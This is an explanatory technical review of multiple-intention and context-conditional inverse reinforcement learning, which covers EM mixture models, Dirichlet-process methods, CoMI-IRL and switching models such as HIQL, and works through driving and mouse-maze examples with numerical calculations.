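# Multiple-intention and context-conditional inverse reinforcement learning

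## What does it mean to infer several reward functions from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what a person, an animal or a machine wants from a record of what it did. A reward function represents these wants by giving a score to each situation, or to each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high total score, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) traces the problem to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who posed it in 1998.

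Economists have worked on much the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard versions of dynamic discrete choice and inverse reinforcement learning are the same statistical model. Kang's intended users include a health economist who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert helicopter pilots. Neither can observe the reward, so they hope to infer it from a log of situations and actions. These logs can be very large. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of travellers' route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

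Multiple-intention IRL and context-conditional IRL allow behaviour to come from several reward functions, or from one that changes with the circumstances. Most IRL methods assume that one fixed reward function explains all the recorded behaviour, which is implausible for many demonstrators. Animals, for example, switch between finding water, resting and exploring, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* points out.

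### The decision process and the choice rule

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s,a,s′) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ. For a driver on a motorway, the state might be the car's lane and speed and the gaps to the cars around it, and the actions might be to overtake or to stay behind. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent as much as the same reward now.

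IRL starts with this object without r. The learner is the researcher or program that infers r. It is given S, A and γ, and is either given T or estimates it. It also has a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The demonstrator is whoever produced those trajectories.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. To get from a reward function to a policy one needs to know how good an action is once its consequences count too. That is the job of Q(s,a), the reward for action a now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

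Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states, and V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′. Overtaking may bring a small immediate penalty and still have a high Q, because the road beyond the lorry is empty. Some papers define V(s′) as the highest Q available in s′, while Rawat and Rust use a smoothed version of that maximum. This choice changes the reward values a method returns, so values from different papers cannot be compared directly.

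If the demonstrator always took the action with the highest Q, a single slip in the log would be enough to rule a reward function out. People in the same recorded state also make different choices, which a strict maximizer with one best action could never do. Many methods therefore use the Boltzmann policy, which economists know as the multinomial logit:

π(a | s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,b))

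The sum runs over all actions b available in s, and β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours actions with higher Q-values. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best action approaches 1. For a given β, the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their Q-values. With β = 1, a difference of one unit gives the better action odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance of being chosen if there are only two actions.

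Economists explain the randomness in a demonstrator's choices by supposing that the demonstrator always picks the best action but has momentary preferences that the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers usually suppose instead that the demonstrator gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang shows that, when their scales are matched, the two explanations imply the same choice probabilities, so behavioural data cannot distinguish them. On the economists' reading, some of what a paper calls noise in someone's behaviour is therefore preference that nobody recorded.

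With a choice rule in hand, IRL becomes a fitting problem. The learner takes a candidate reward function r, computes Q and the Boltzmann policy πᵣ that follows from it, and looks up the probability of each recorded action. The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of those probabilities:

L(r) = Σ log πᵣ(a | s), over every recorded pair of state and action

The learner then searches for the r that makes L(r) as large as possible. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, illustrate this on a grid of 25 squares with a start, a goal and some puddles. One recorded path reaches the goal by a shortest route that misses the puddles. A reward for the goal alone would explain this path, but it would make many other shortest paths equally likely, so each would have a low probability. The best-fitting reward also scores puddles below dry ground,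 which makes the recorded path more likely, with a probability of about 0.17. The walker may have disliked puddles or missed them by chance, and one path is not enough to tell which. Even with unlimited data, many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

### A driver with two kinds of day

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues motivate their method with a driver who is trying to get to the store safely one day and rushing to a meeting on another. An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong when a single reward function has to cover both days.

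Suppose the driver repeatedly comes up behind a slow lorry and can either overtake or stay behind. The Q of overtaking is two units higher than that of staying on meeting days, and two units lower on shopping days. With β = 1, the driver overtakes 88 per cent of the time on meeting days and 12 per cent of the time on shopping days. If we record equal numbers of choices from both kinds of day, discard the dates and fit one reward function, the best fit has a gap of zero between the two Q values, because half of all the recorded choices are to overtake. This fit describes a driver who doesn't care about passing the lorry, when the real driver had a strong preference on both kinds of day, in opposite directions.

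The log contains evidence that the compromise is wrong. If the driver were indifferent, ten choices in a day would usually split somewhere near the middle, and a day with nine or more choices of the same kind would occur about once in fifty. The real driver has such a day about two times in three. This clumping allows a method to recover the two kinds of day from unlabelled data. With only one lorry per day, the method could not do this, because a driver with two kinds of day and a driver with no preference would leave the same record. If the days were labelled, the problem would split into two ordinary IRL problems.

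Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tested pooling on a simulated three-lane highway. One person drove in four styles, including one that avoided collisions and stayed on the road and another that hit every car. A learner that treated all the driving as a single style did worse than learners that first sorted it into groups. This confirms that pooling hurts performance when demonstrations conflict, but the person was driving in extreme styles on request, so the experiment doesn't show how much pooling would hurt with ordinary drivers.

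### Where the reward can vary

A *context* is a feature of the situation that the learner observes and on which the reward may depend. A *mode*, also called an intention, a latent class or a hidden mode, is an unobserved variable that determines which reward function is active. K is the number of modes that a model assumes or finds. For example, whether the driver has a meeting at nine is a context if the driver's calendar is in the data, and otherwise a mode that the learner has to infer from the driving.

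Methods differ in where they let the reward vary, and so in what they leave for the learner to work out.

| Structure | Example | What the learner observes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different demonstrators with different rewards | Pilots flying the same flight plan | States and actions, sometimes names | Each demonstrator's reward function, and which demonstrators share one |
| One demonstrator whose reward differs between episodes | The driver with two kinds of day | States and actions, and where each episode begins and ends | The mode of each episode, and the reward function of each mode |
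| A reward that changes within an episode | A mouse that looks for water and then heads home | States and actions | The mode at every step, the moments of change, and the reward functions |
| A reward that depends on an observed context | A clinician treating patients of different ages | States, actions and the context | The rule that turns a context into a reward function |

Demonstrators can differ greatly even when the task leaves them little choice. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) cites earlier work on airline pilots who flew a flight plan specified in advance, yet differed so much that learning from a single trajectory and ignoring the rest was more practical.

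If trajectories aren't labelled by driver, a learner cannot tell whether two reward functions belong to one driver whose preferences change or to two drivers with different preferences, because the same mathematics describes both cases. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) uses a single model for one expert with several tasks and for several experts with different preferences. Models that assign each whole trajectory to one of K modes are called mixture models. Learners often fit them with expectation-maximization (EM), an algorithm that alternates between estimating which mode produced each trajectory and refitting the rewards. Finding two reward functions in a thousand anonymous trips is no evidence that any one driver's values change from day to day, which can only be tested by knowing who drove each trip.

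There is much more to infer when the intention can change within an episode. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, give the example of a robot arm that reaches, grasps and places in one recording. They formalize such cases as a hidden-intention Markov decision process, in which a mode selects the reward function at every time step. Models of this kind are called switching models. With three modes and a trajectory of 500 steps, there are three possible mode sequences if the mode stays fixed, but 3^500 if it can change at every step, so the learner needs a further assumption about how modes follow one another. The reward functions are also harder to identify. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the usual ambiguity can arise at every time step when rewards vary over time.

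Change within an episode can also be gradual. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier model by Ashwood and colleagues in which an animal's goals gain and lose weight smoothly, as they might with fatigue, satiation or curiosity. Zhu and colleagues instead favour discrete switches between separate modes.

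When the context is observed, the model does not need hidden modes. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, distinguish context from state with a medical example. A patient's heart rate and blood pressure are part of the state because they change during treatment, while age and weight are context because they stay constant and affect which treatment is best. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, similarly write a driver's reward as R(s,a | c), where the context c can include the destination, the purpose of the trip, the time of day and the weather. They assume that c stays fixed during a trip and that the driver's actions do not directly affect it. This approach is attractive because a good mapping from contexts to rewards should also work for contexts that never occurred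 in the data.

Whether a demonstrator has several reward functions depends partly on what the modeller counts as the state. The modeller can always add the context to the state, so that being late for a meeting becomes part of the driver's situation in the same way as being in the left lane. A single reward function over this larger state then covers both the days when the driver is late and the days when they are not. I do not think this makes the idea of having several reward functions empty.

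However we write the reward functions, the claim is that the driver prefers different things on different days, even behind the same lorry on the same road, and that something about the day predicts those preferences.

Real data sets often combine these structures. Sheng and colleagues analyse maze recordings from ten mice, and each mouse may also change its goal within minutes. A mode inferred from such data could be a state that every mouse passes through or the habits of one or two mice.

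### Values or noise, and how many

A method set to infer K reward functions will output K of them, whatever the data, so they could be situational values or fitted noise. A situational value is a reward function that recurs whenever a kind of situation recurs, and that predicts new behaviour in that kind of situation.

Suppose the driver is indifferent to the lorry. By chance, the driver will still choose to overtake seven times out of ten on some days and only three on others. A model with two modes can sort these into bold days and cautious days. It will fit the log a little better, because a more flexible model can always match the data it was fitted to at least as well, but the distinction won't help predict behaviour on new days. The usual check is the held-out log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a fitted model gives to behaviour not used in fitting. This check is sensible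 but limited, since a model may also predict well because it has picked up a habit or an unrecorded feature of the road.

The answer matters because people want reward functions they can reuse when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while a reward function carries over. A reward function that captures only noise doesn't provide this benefit.

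The amount of data limits how many reward functions can be inferred, because each additional one must be estimated from the same fixed set of trajectories. This is still a problem when the context is observed. For example, ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible contexts, while the mouse recordings just mentioned contain 238 trajectories.

Researchers disagree about whether K, the number of hidden modes, is a fact about the agent or a choice for the researcher. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the K that a model assumes from the true number of modes, which they say is often unavailable and hard to specify. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise stresses inferring the number from the data and warns against guessing too low or too high. Zhu and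 colleagues, however, consider it an advantage that researchers set K by hand, because they can choose the level of detail that suits their scientific interest. The first two papers treat a driver as having a definite number of modes, which a model can get wrong. On Zhu and colleagues' view, a report that a driver has three sets of values partly reflects the level of detail the researcher chose.

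## How can whole demonstrations be sorted by reward function?

When the days in the driver's log are unlabeled, we need the two reward functions to sort them, but we need the sorted days to fit the reward functions. The methods in this section handle this circularity in different ways, but they all assume that the mode stays fixed throughout each trajectory.

### Alternating between modes and rewards

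Babeş-Vroman and colleagues built their 2011 method on EM, which alternates between sorting the trajectories and refitting the rewards. The researcher chooses the number of modes, K, and the method starts with a random reward function for each. Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as speed or the number of collisions, and the method learns the weights θⱼ for each mode j. Each mode also has a prior probability ρⱼ, the expected share of trajectories that come from it.

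The expectation step computes the posterior probability that trajectory i came from mode j:

zᵢⱼ = ρⱼ Π πⱼ(a | s) / Σ ρₖ Π πₖ(a | s)

The products run over every state and action in the trajectory, and the sum runs over all K modes. πⱼ is the Boltzmann policy for mode j's current reward function.

Suppose a trajectory contains four decisions. Mode A gives each observed action a probability of 0.8, and mode B gives it 0.5. The whole trajectory then has probability 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 under A and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 under B. With equal priors, the posterior probability of A is 0.4096 / (0.4096 + 0.0625), or 0.87. If the prior probability of B were four times that of A, the posterior probability of A would be 0.62. An action equally likely under both modes doesn't change the posterior, because it multiplies both products by the same number.

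Small differences in action probabilities add up over a long trajectory. If mode A gives each of 100 observed actions a probability of 0.55 and mode B gives it 0.50, the odds in favour of A reach nearly 14,000 to 1. The method can therefore assign long trajectories with near certainty even when the modes hardly differ, so a confident assignment is poor evidence that the modes represent distinct values.

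The maximization step refits the model to these posteriors. The new ρⱼ is the average of zᵢⱼ over all the trajectories. The method then runs ordinary IRL once for each mode, on all the data, and weights each trajectory by its posterior:

θⱼ = the θ that maximizes Σ zᵢⱼ log Pr(trajectory i | θ)

The method counts the example trajectory as 0.87 of a trajectory when it fits A's reward function and as 0.13 of one when it fits B's. It then recomputes the posteriors with the new reward functions, and the two steps repeat.

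The fitted modes can also help a learner imitate someone new from only a little of their behaviour. The learner computes the posterior probability of each mode given the new trajectory, averages the K reward functions weighted by those posteriors, and plans as if the average were the true reward. This maximizes expected reward because a policy's total reward is linear in the reward function. However, the average depends on the scale of each reward function. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues fix β at 0.5 for every mode, so a mode with very consistent behaviour gets larger reward weights and has more influence on the average.

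They first tested the sorting on the 25-square grid with puddles. Five paths came from a simulated walker that avoided the puddles, and seven came from one that ignored them. With K set to 5, ten rounds of EM produced two distinct policies and three copies of them, so the extra modes did no harm. After the first round, a path that either walker might have taken had a 0.3 probability of belonging to the puddle-avoider. They matched the fitted modes to the walkers by hand, which requires already knowing what the modes should be.

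In the highway test with four driving styles, the recordings lasted from ten seconds to two minutes, and K was 6. The new trajectory came from a style that avoided other cars but allowed leaving the road. Learners that used EM earned more reward under that style than a learner trained only on the new trajectory, so the old demonstrations helped once the method had sorted them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also tried seven single-reward methods inside EM, and the two that maximize likelihood did best. They plot these results as curves without stating the size of the gaps, and they evaluated only this style.

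### Letting the number of modes grow

EM needs a value of K in advance. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed this requirement with a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that always leaves some probability for a new group. Given M trajectories, the prior probability that one of them joins a mode holding n of the others is n / (M − 1 + α), and the probability that it opens a new mode is α / (M − 1 + α). A larger concentration parameter α makes new modes more likely. With twelve trajectories and α = 1, a mode that holds five of the other eleven has a prior probability of 5/12, and a new mode has 1/12.

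Choi and Kim's algorithm proposes a mode for each trajectory, one at a time, with these probabilities. If the mode is new, the algorithm draws a reward function for it at random. The trajectory moves to the proposed mode if that mode's reward function makes it at least as likely as the current one does. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed likelihood divided by the current one. The algorithm then adjusts each reward function towards a better fit, with some random noise, and starts another round. A mode disappears when it loses its last trajectory. The algorithm returns many plausible groupings, whereas EM would return only one.

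Choi and Kim compared the Dirichlet process with EM on a simulated highway, using three short trajectories from each of three drivers. They measured how much value, under the driver's true reward function, a learner loses by acting on the reward function it inferred. The loss was about 0.35 for the Dirichlet process and 0.52 for a method that fitted each trajectory separately. EM's loss was 0.89 with K = 6 and 4.53 with K = 3, the correct number of groups. With K = 3, EM ended with 2.2 groups on average, so it usually merged drivers with different preferences.

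The Dirichlet process made mistakes too when Choi and Kim applied it to twelve recordings of the video game *Mario Bros*, three from each of four playing styles. It found five modes, grouping one of the coin collector's games with the expert's and giving one of the enemy killer's games a mode of its own. Both of the enemy killer's modes reward killing enemies and penalize collecting coins, with a coin penalty of 1 in one and 0.42 in the other. That difference seems too small to indicate two sets of values.

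*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines the same prior with neural networks. All modes share one large network that processes the features of a state, and each mode has its own small network that converts the output into a reward. When a trajectory opens a new mode, the method adds another small network. In a test on grids with between one and six true reward functions, letting K vary gave better imitation than fixing it at 2 or 5. The researcher no longer chooses K directly but still influences it by choosing α. With three true reward functions, imitation was best when α was between 0.5 and 1. Lower values produced fewer modes, higher values produced more, and both made imitation worse. Whether a Dirichlet process finds the true number of reward functions given enough data is a separate question.

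### Why EM needs a good starting point

EM did worse with the correct K than with twice as many modes, which Choi and Kim attribute to a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. If EM assigns two drivers to the same mode in an early round, it fits a compromise reward function to both. That function may then explain each driver better than any other mode's does, so both stay in that mode. Extra modes make this less likely.

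Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, instead initialize EM better. They add up the features along each trajectory, with later steps discounted, and sort the totals into K clusters with k-means, which groups nearby points. They use each cluster to set the initial reward function for one mode, then run EM.

Their theory says when this should work. It measures the similarity of two trajectories by the inner product of their feature totals, φ(τ)·φ(τ′). Under the separation condition, a typical trajectory τ of one mode must be more similar to every typical trajectory τ₁ of that mode than to any trajectory τ₂ of another mode, by a margin d greater than zero:

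φ(τ)·φ(τ₁) − φ(τ)·φ(τ₂) ≥ d

The typical trajectories of a mode must also lie close together. The theory tolerates a minority of atypical trajectories, within limits, and a share δ of each cluster that k-means gets wrong. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the next round of EM will then change a trajectory's membership probabilities by a total of at most ε, averaged over the trajectories:

ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) · 2(K − 1) / (B + K − 1)

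Here B grows exponentially with the margin, so ε is close to zero when the modes are far apart and k-means makes few mistakes. The paper calls such a start near-optimal. But a small ε only means that EM's estimates have almost stopped changing, which would also be true at a bad local optimum.

The experiments are more persuasive. Snoswell and colleagues generated 100 random grids, each with three modes and 100 demonstrations. EM needed about 3 rounds from their best warm start and 17 from a random one. The error in the reward functions was 3.70 with the warm start and 6.75 with the random one, compared with 3.65 for a learner given the true labels.

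However, the held-out log-likelihoods were almost the same with the warm start (−19.65) and without it (−20.05), and the difference was well within the uncertainty. Two models can therefore predict new behaviour about equally well even when one model's reward functions are much further from the truth.

Real data may not satisfy the separation condition. Snoswell and colleagues think that GPS records from taxis violated it substantially, and on those records the simpler version of their warm start saved no rounds.

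### Sorting without a model of the environment

The method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues needs the transition rule and solves a planning problem for every candidate reward function. This becomes impractical for robots with continuous positions and speeds. Mone and colleagues estimated that a Bayesian method that infers K would need about 50 hours for one round on 30,000 recorded steps if it had to plan each time.

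Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues (2020), in *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions*, use only the recorded trajectories. They first fit a policy to each demonstrator's behaviour. If that policy is the best one for some reward function, no small change to it can raise the expected total reward, so the gradient of that total is zero. They look for reward weights that make the estimated gradient zero, and allow for more error where the estimate is less certain. This gives every set of weights a likelihood, which they use in the same two-step EM procedure. With five trajectories per demonstrator on a grid with puddles, their method took 1.3 seconds, compared with 61 seconds for Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method. It must still be given K, as well as which demonstrator produced each trajectory.

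Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. The discriminator's output serves as the policy's reward, which is higher when the two are harder to tell apart. InfoGAIL gives the policy an extra input, a latent code that takes one of K values, and trains the policy so that the value can be inferred from its behaviour. Each value then corresponds to a mode. Ess-InfoGAIL, a later version, also uses a small number of labelled demonstrations. Mone and colleagues object that these methods learn the groups and the rewards together, so a policy that never masters one of the behaviours also makes the grouping worse. When the results are poor, it is hard to tell whether the grouping or the reward learning failed.

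### Grouping by dynamics first

CoMI-IRL, the method that Mone and colleagues propose instead, groups the trajectories before it fits any reward. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to turn each trajectory into a list of 32 numbers. During training, each trajectory passes through the network twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Training makes the two resulting lists more similar to each other and the lists of different trajectories less similar. It also makes the lists for short segments of the same trajectory more similar. Trajectories with similar movements should then end up with similar lists.

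The next step links every trajectory to its nearest neighbours. If the links form disconnected groups, each group becomes a mode. Otherwise, the method searches for densely linked communities and keeps the grouping that changes least when the method's settings change slightly. The user therefore doesn't have to specify K. Finally, the method fits a separate reward function to each group, using either GAIL or a related adversarial method, AIRL.

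Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. Reacher and Pusher are arms with six possible goals. Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah can move forwards, move backwards or stay balanced. The researchers trained one expert policy for each goal or movement and recorded 100 demonstrations from each policy. The table gives the normalized mutual information between the groups each method found and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

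| Robot | True K | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | CoMI-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL performed best on every robot when K was correct, but even then it matched CoMI-IRL only on Hopper. Its performance dropped sharply when K was wrong, though the test was harsh. To simulate a K that was too high, the authors duplicated the labelled demonstrations, in effect labelling identical behaviour as different modes. They also tuned their own method, CoMI-IRL, by hand but ran Ess-InfoGAIL with its published settings.

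CoMI-IRL's policies also earned more reward than Ess-InfoGAIL's, but not all of the gain came from the grouping. Ess-InfoGAIL is built on GAIL, so the fair comparison is with the GAIL version of CoMI-IRL. On Reacher, with Ess-InfoGAIL given the correct K, that version was ahead by 2.37 standard deviations of the paired differences. On Pusher it was ahead by only 0.23, while the AIRL version was ahead by 2.05, so most of the advantage on Pusher came from changing the reward-learning method.

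Mone and colleagues also measured the distance between the learned and true reward functions, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. On the four robots other than Reacher, the better version of CoMI-IRL scored between 0.34 and 0.58, and Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K scored between 0.62 and 0.70. But plain k-means on the original trajectories, followed by the same reward-learning methods, did about as well as CoMI-IRL. On Walker2d, k-means with K = 12 matched the true groups poorly (0.45) but still reached a reward distance of 0.58. The benefit seems to come mainly from fitting each group's reward separately, much less from the transformer.

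CoMI-IRL can add new behaviours without retraining everything, but the number of modes it reports can then depend on the order in which the data arrive. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, it found exactly three modes when it had all the demonstrations from the start, but more than three when one movement was held back and added later.

### What a grouping that ignores rewards can miss

On Reacher, CoMI-IRL found twelve groups for six goals. Mone and colleagues looked at the arm's joints and found that each goal had two groups, one with the elbow bent up and one with it bent down. They count this as a success because a user can now choose how the arm should bend, which is useful for controlling a robot. But the grouping is wrong as an account of what the demonstrator wants, since the true reward depends only on how close the fingertip is to the target.

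The split also made the inferred rewards less accurate. CoMI-IRL's reward distance on Reacher was 0.71 at best, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each goal lowered the distance to 0.54, but this requires knowing which two groups share a goal, which CoMI-IRL does not identify.

The same thing can happen when one person starts from different places. A driver who goes to the same store from home one day and from work the next may make opposite turns on the two trips but have the same reward function. Ramponi and colleagues tested a similar case on their grid. Three simulated agents all wanted to reach the goal without crossing puddles, but one set off upwards, one downwards and one in either direction at random. Their EM method grouped the three together and separated them from agents that ignored the puddles. It could not recover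 the right weights from the upward agent alone but could when it combined that agent with the downward one, so separating the agents by route would have lost useful evidence.

Different rewards can also produce similar behaviour. If the behaviour is identical, no method can separate the rewards from those trajectories alone. Trajectories that differ in only a few choices are harder for CoMI-IRL than for EM. For example, two long drives might each contain hours of ordinary lane-keeping and four decisions about whether to overtake a lorry. In the EM posterior, the lane-keeping cancels out because both modes predict it equally well, so the assignment depends on the four decisions. Nothing makes CoMI-IRL's network give those decisions extra weight, and it might group the drives by how heavy the traffic was. CoMI-IRL also puts each trajectory in a single group, whereas EM can divide an ambiguous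 one between two modes.

The warm start used by Snoswell and colleagues partly avoids these problems. It also begins by grouping behaviour without using rewards, but EM can then move a trajectory to another mode whose reward function explains it better. CoMI-IRL's groups could also be used to initialise EM.

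## How do models detect a change of reward within one episode?

Suppose the driver sets off late for a meeting and overtakes every lorry for half an hour, then hears that the meeting is cancelled and stays behind the lorries for the rest of the trip. A method that assigns one reward function to each whole trajectory misses this change. A switching model can assign a separate mode to each step, but a single choice is weak evidence about which mode is active. The model therefore needs an assumption about how the reward at one step relates to the reward at the next. The methods in this section differ mainly in that assumption.

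### Grouping single steps

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the fewest assumptions about time. They use the same kind of prior as Choi and Kim, but group individual steps instead of whole trajectories. Each group has a subgoal state g, and its reward is a positive constant at g and zero everywhere else. Complex behaviour comes from several of these simple rewards. Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, built on the same premise, that a reward can be simpler if it only has to hold locally rather than for the whole trajectory.

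The algorithm goes through the steps one at a time and draws a group for each:

P(step i joins group j) ∝ n(j) · P(aᵢ | sᵢ, gⱼ)

Here n(j) is the number of other steps in the group, and the second factor is the Boltzmann probability of the recorded action for someone heading to that group's subgoal. For a new group, the concentration parameter α replaces n(j). The algorithm then draws a new subgoal for each group, favouring subgoals that make the group's actions likely, and starts another round.

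Michini and How limit the possible subgoals to states the demonstrator visited. This lets them solve one planning problem per visited state at the start and none afterwards. On a grid of 400 squares, this initial planning took 15.3 seconds and each round took 0.21 seconds, while three single-reward methods took 1.16 to 3.27 seconds per round.

The formula does not refer to time, so shuffling the steps would not change the result. This helps with circular tasks. When a simulated demonstrator visited its subgoals and returned to its starting square, the method recovered all four subgoals, while the three single-reward methods never converged on a policy that matched the behaviour.

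The drawback is that nothing in the model makes a mode persist from one choice to the next. In the earlier example, the driver has one reward function for hurried days and another for relaxed days. Suppose the driver overtakes, stays behind one lorry, and overtakes again. Staying behind has a probability of 0.12 in the hurried mode and 0.88 in the relaxed mode. If the two groups are equally large, the method assigns the middle choice to the relaxed group with probability 0.88, whatever the driver did just before and after. Zhu and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of Dirichlet process mixtures, which often create redundant modes and switch rapidly between them.

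Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, used a "sticky" prior, which addresses this problem. Their hierarchical Dirichlet process gives each mode its own probabilities for which mode comes next, still without fixing K. The sticky version adds a bonus κ to the chance that a mode follows itself. In its standard form, the expected probability of staying in a mode is

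(αb + κ) / (α + κ)

where b is the mode's overall share and α again controls the concentration. With α = 2 and b = 0.25, this is 0.25 without the bonus and 0.85 with κ = 8. A mode with those chances of continuing would last 1.3 steps on average in the first case and 6.7 in the second. The prior has a cost of its own, since a strong bonus also makes the model treat a real but brief change of mind as a slip.

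These methods are slow when the rewards are more complex than single subgoals. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) addresses this problem, explaining that every sample requires planning and that the computation grows with both the number of trajectories and the number of groups.

### Rewards that drift

Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning (DIRL) does without modes. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward at time t as a weighted sum of K goal maps:

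r(s,t) = Σ w(k,t) u(k,s)

A goal map u(k,s) gives every state a fixed score. One map might score the place where a mouse can drink, and another its home. The weight w(k,t) sets how much map k counts at time t, and it follows a random walk:

w(k,t) = w(k,t−1) + ε, where ε is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ²

The goal maps greatly reduce the number of parameters to estimate. Setting a separate reward for each of S states at each of T time steps would take ST parameters. K maps take SK parameters and their weights take TK, for a total of (S + T)K. For a maze with 127 positions, trajectories of 20 steps and two maps, that is 294 parameters instead of 2,540.

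The random walk also penalizes changes in the weights. It subtracts the square of each change, divided by 2σ², from the log-probability that fitting maximizes. With σ = 0.1, the penalty is 50 for a weight that rises by 1 in a single step and 5 for one that rises by 0.1 in each of ten steps. Inferring a sudden change therefore takes much stronger evidence than inferring a gradual one of the same size.

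To fit the model, Ashwood and colleagues alternate between two steps. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the maps to make the recorded actions more likely, with a penalty on large map values. Then they hold the maps fixed and adjust the weights, with the random-walk penalty. They choose K, σ and the discount factor by how well the model predicts held-out trajectories. Each time step has its own reward function, so the method must solve a separate planning problem for each step. For a small maze, they could still fit about 4,000 decisions in 20 minutes on a laptop.

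A more serious restriction is that all trajectories share the same reward weights at any given step. This would suit a driver whose meeting is always cancelled ten minutes into the trip, but not one who gets the news at a different time each day. Ashwood and colleagues therefore selected mouse trajectories with a similar course before fitting, and they say the method needs over a hundred of them.

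### Modes that follow a Markov chain

Zhu and colleagues' hierarchical inverse Q-learning (HIQL) lets each trajectory switch modes at its own times. The modes follow a Markov chain, so the next mode depends only on the current one. The chain starts in mode i with probability Π(i) and moves from mode i to mode j with probability Λ(i,j).

HIQL uses EM, as Babeş-Vroman and colleagues did for whole trajectories, but the expectation step is harder because it has to consider every possible sequence of modes. The forward-backward algorithm avoids listing them by passing through the trajectory twice. The forward pass computes F(t,i), the joint probability of the record up to time t and of mode i at that time:

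F(0,i) = Π(i) πᵢ(a₀ | s₀)

F(t,i) = [Σ F(t−1,j) Λ(j,i)] πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)

The sum runs over the modes j that could have been active one step earlier. The backward pass starts at the end of the trajectory, where B is 1 for every mode, and computes the probability of everything after time t if mode i is active at t:

B(t,i) = Σ Λ(i,j) πⱼ(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) B(t+1,j)

The probability of mode i at time t, given the whole trajectory, is F(t,i) B(t,i) divided by the sum of F(t,j) B(t,j) over all modes j.

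The driver who overtakes, stays behind and overtakes again shows what the two passes contribute. Let both modes be equally likely at the start, and let each continue with a probability of 0.95. After the first choice, F is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for the hurried mode and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for the relaxed mode. For the second choice, the forward pass gives:

Hurried: (0.44 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05) × 0.12 = 0.051

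Relaxed: (0.44 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.95) × 0.88 = 0.070

At this point the hurried mode has a probability of 42 per cent. The backward pass then adds the evidence from the third choice. The probability of overtaking next is 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.842 if the driver is hurried at the second lorry, and 0.158 if the driver is relaxed. Multiplying the two passes together raises the probability of the hurried mode to 79 per cent. The choice at the second lorry now looks like a slip, because the driver overtook the first and third lorries. Michini and How's method, which ignores order, would have put the probability of the hurried mode at 12 per cent.

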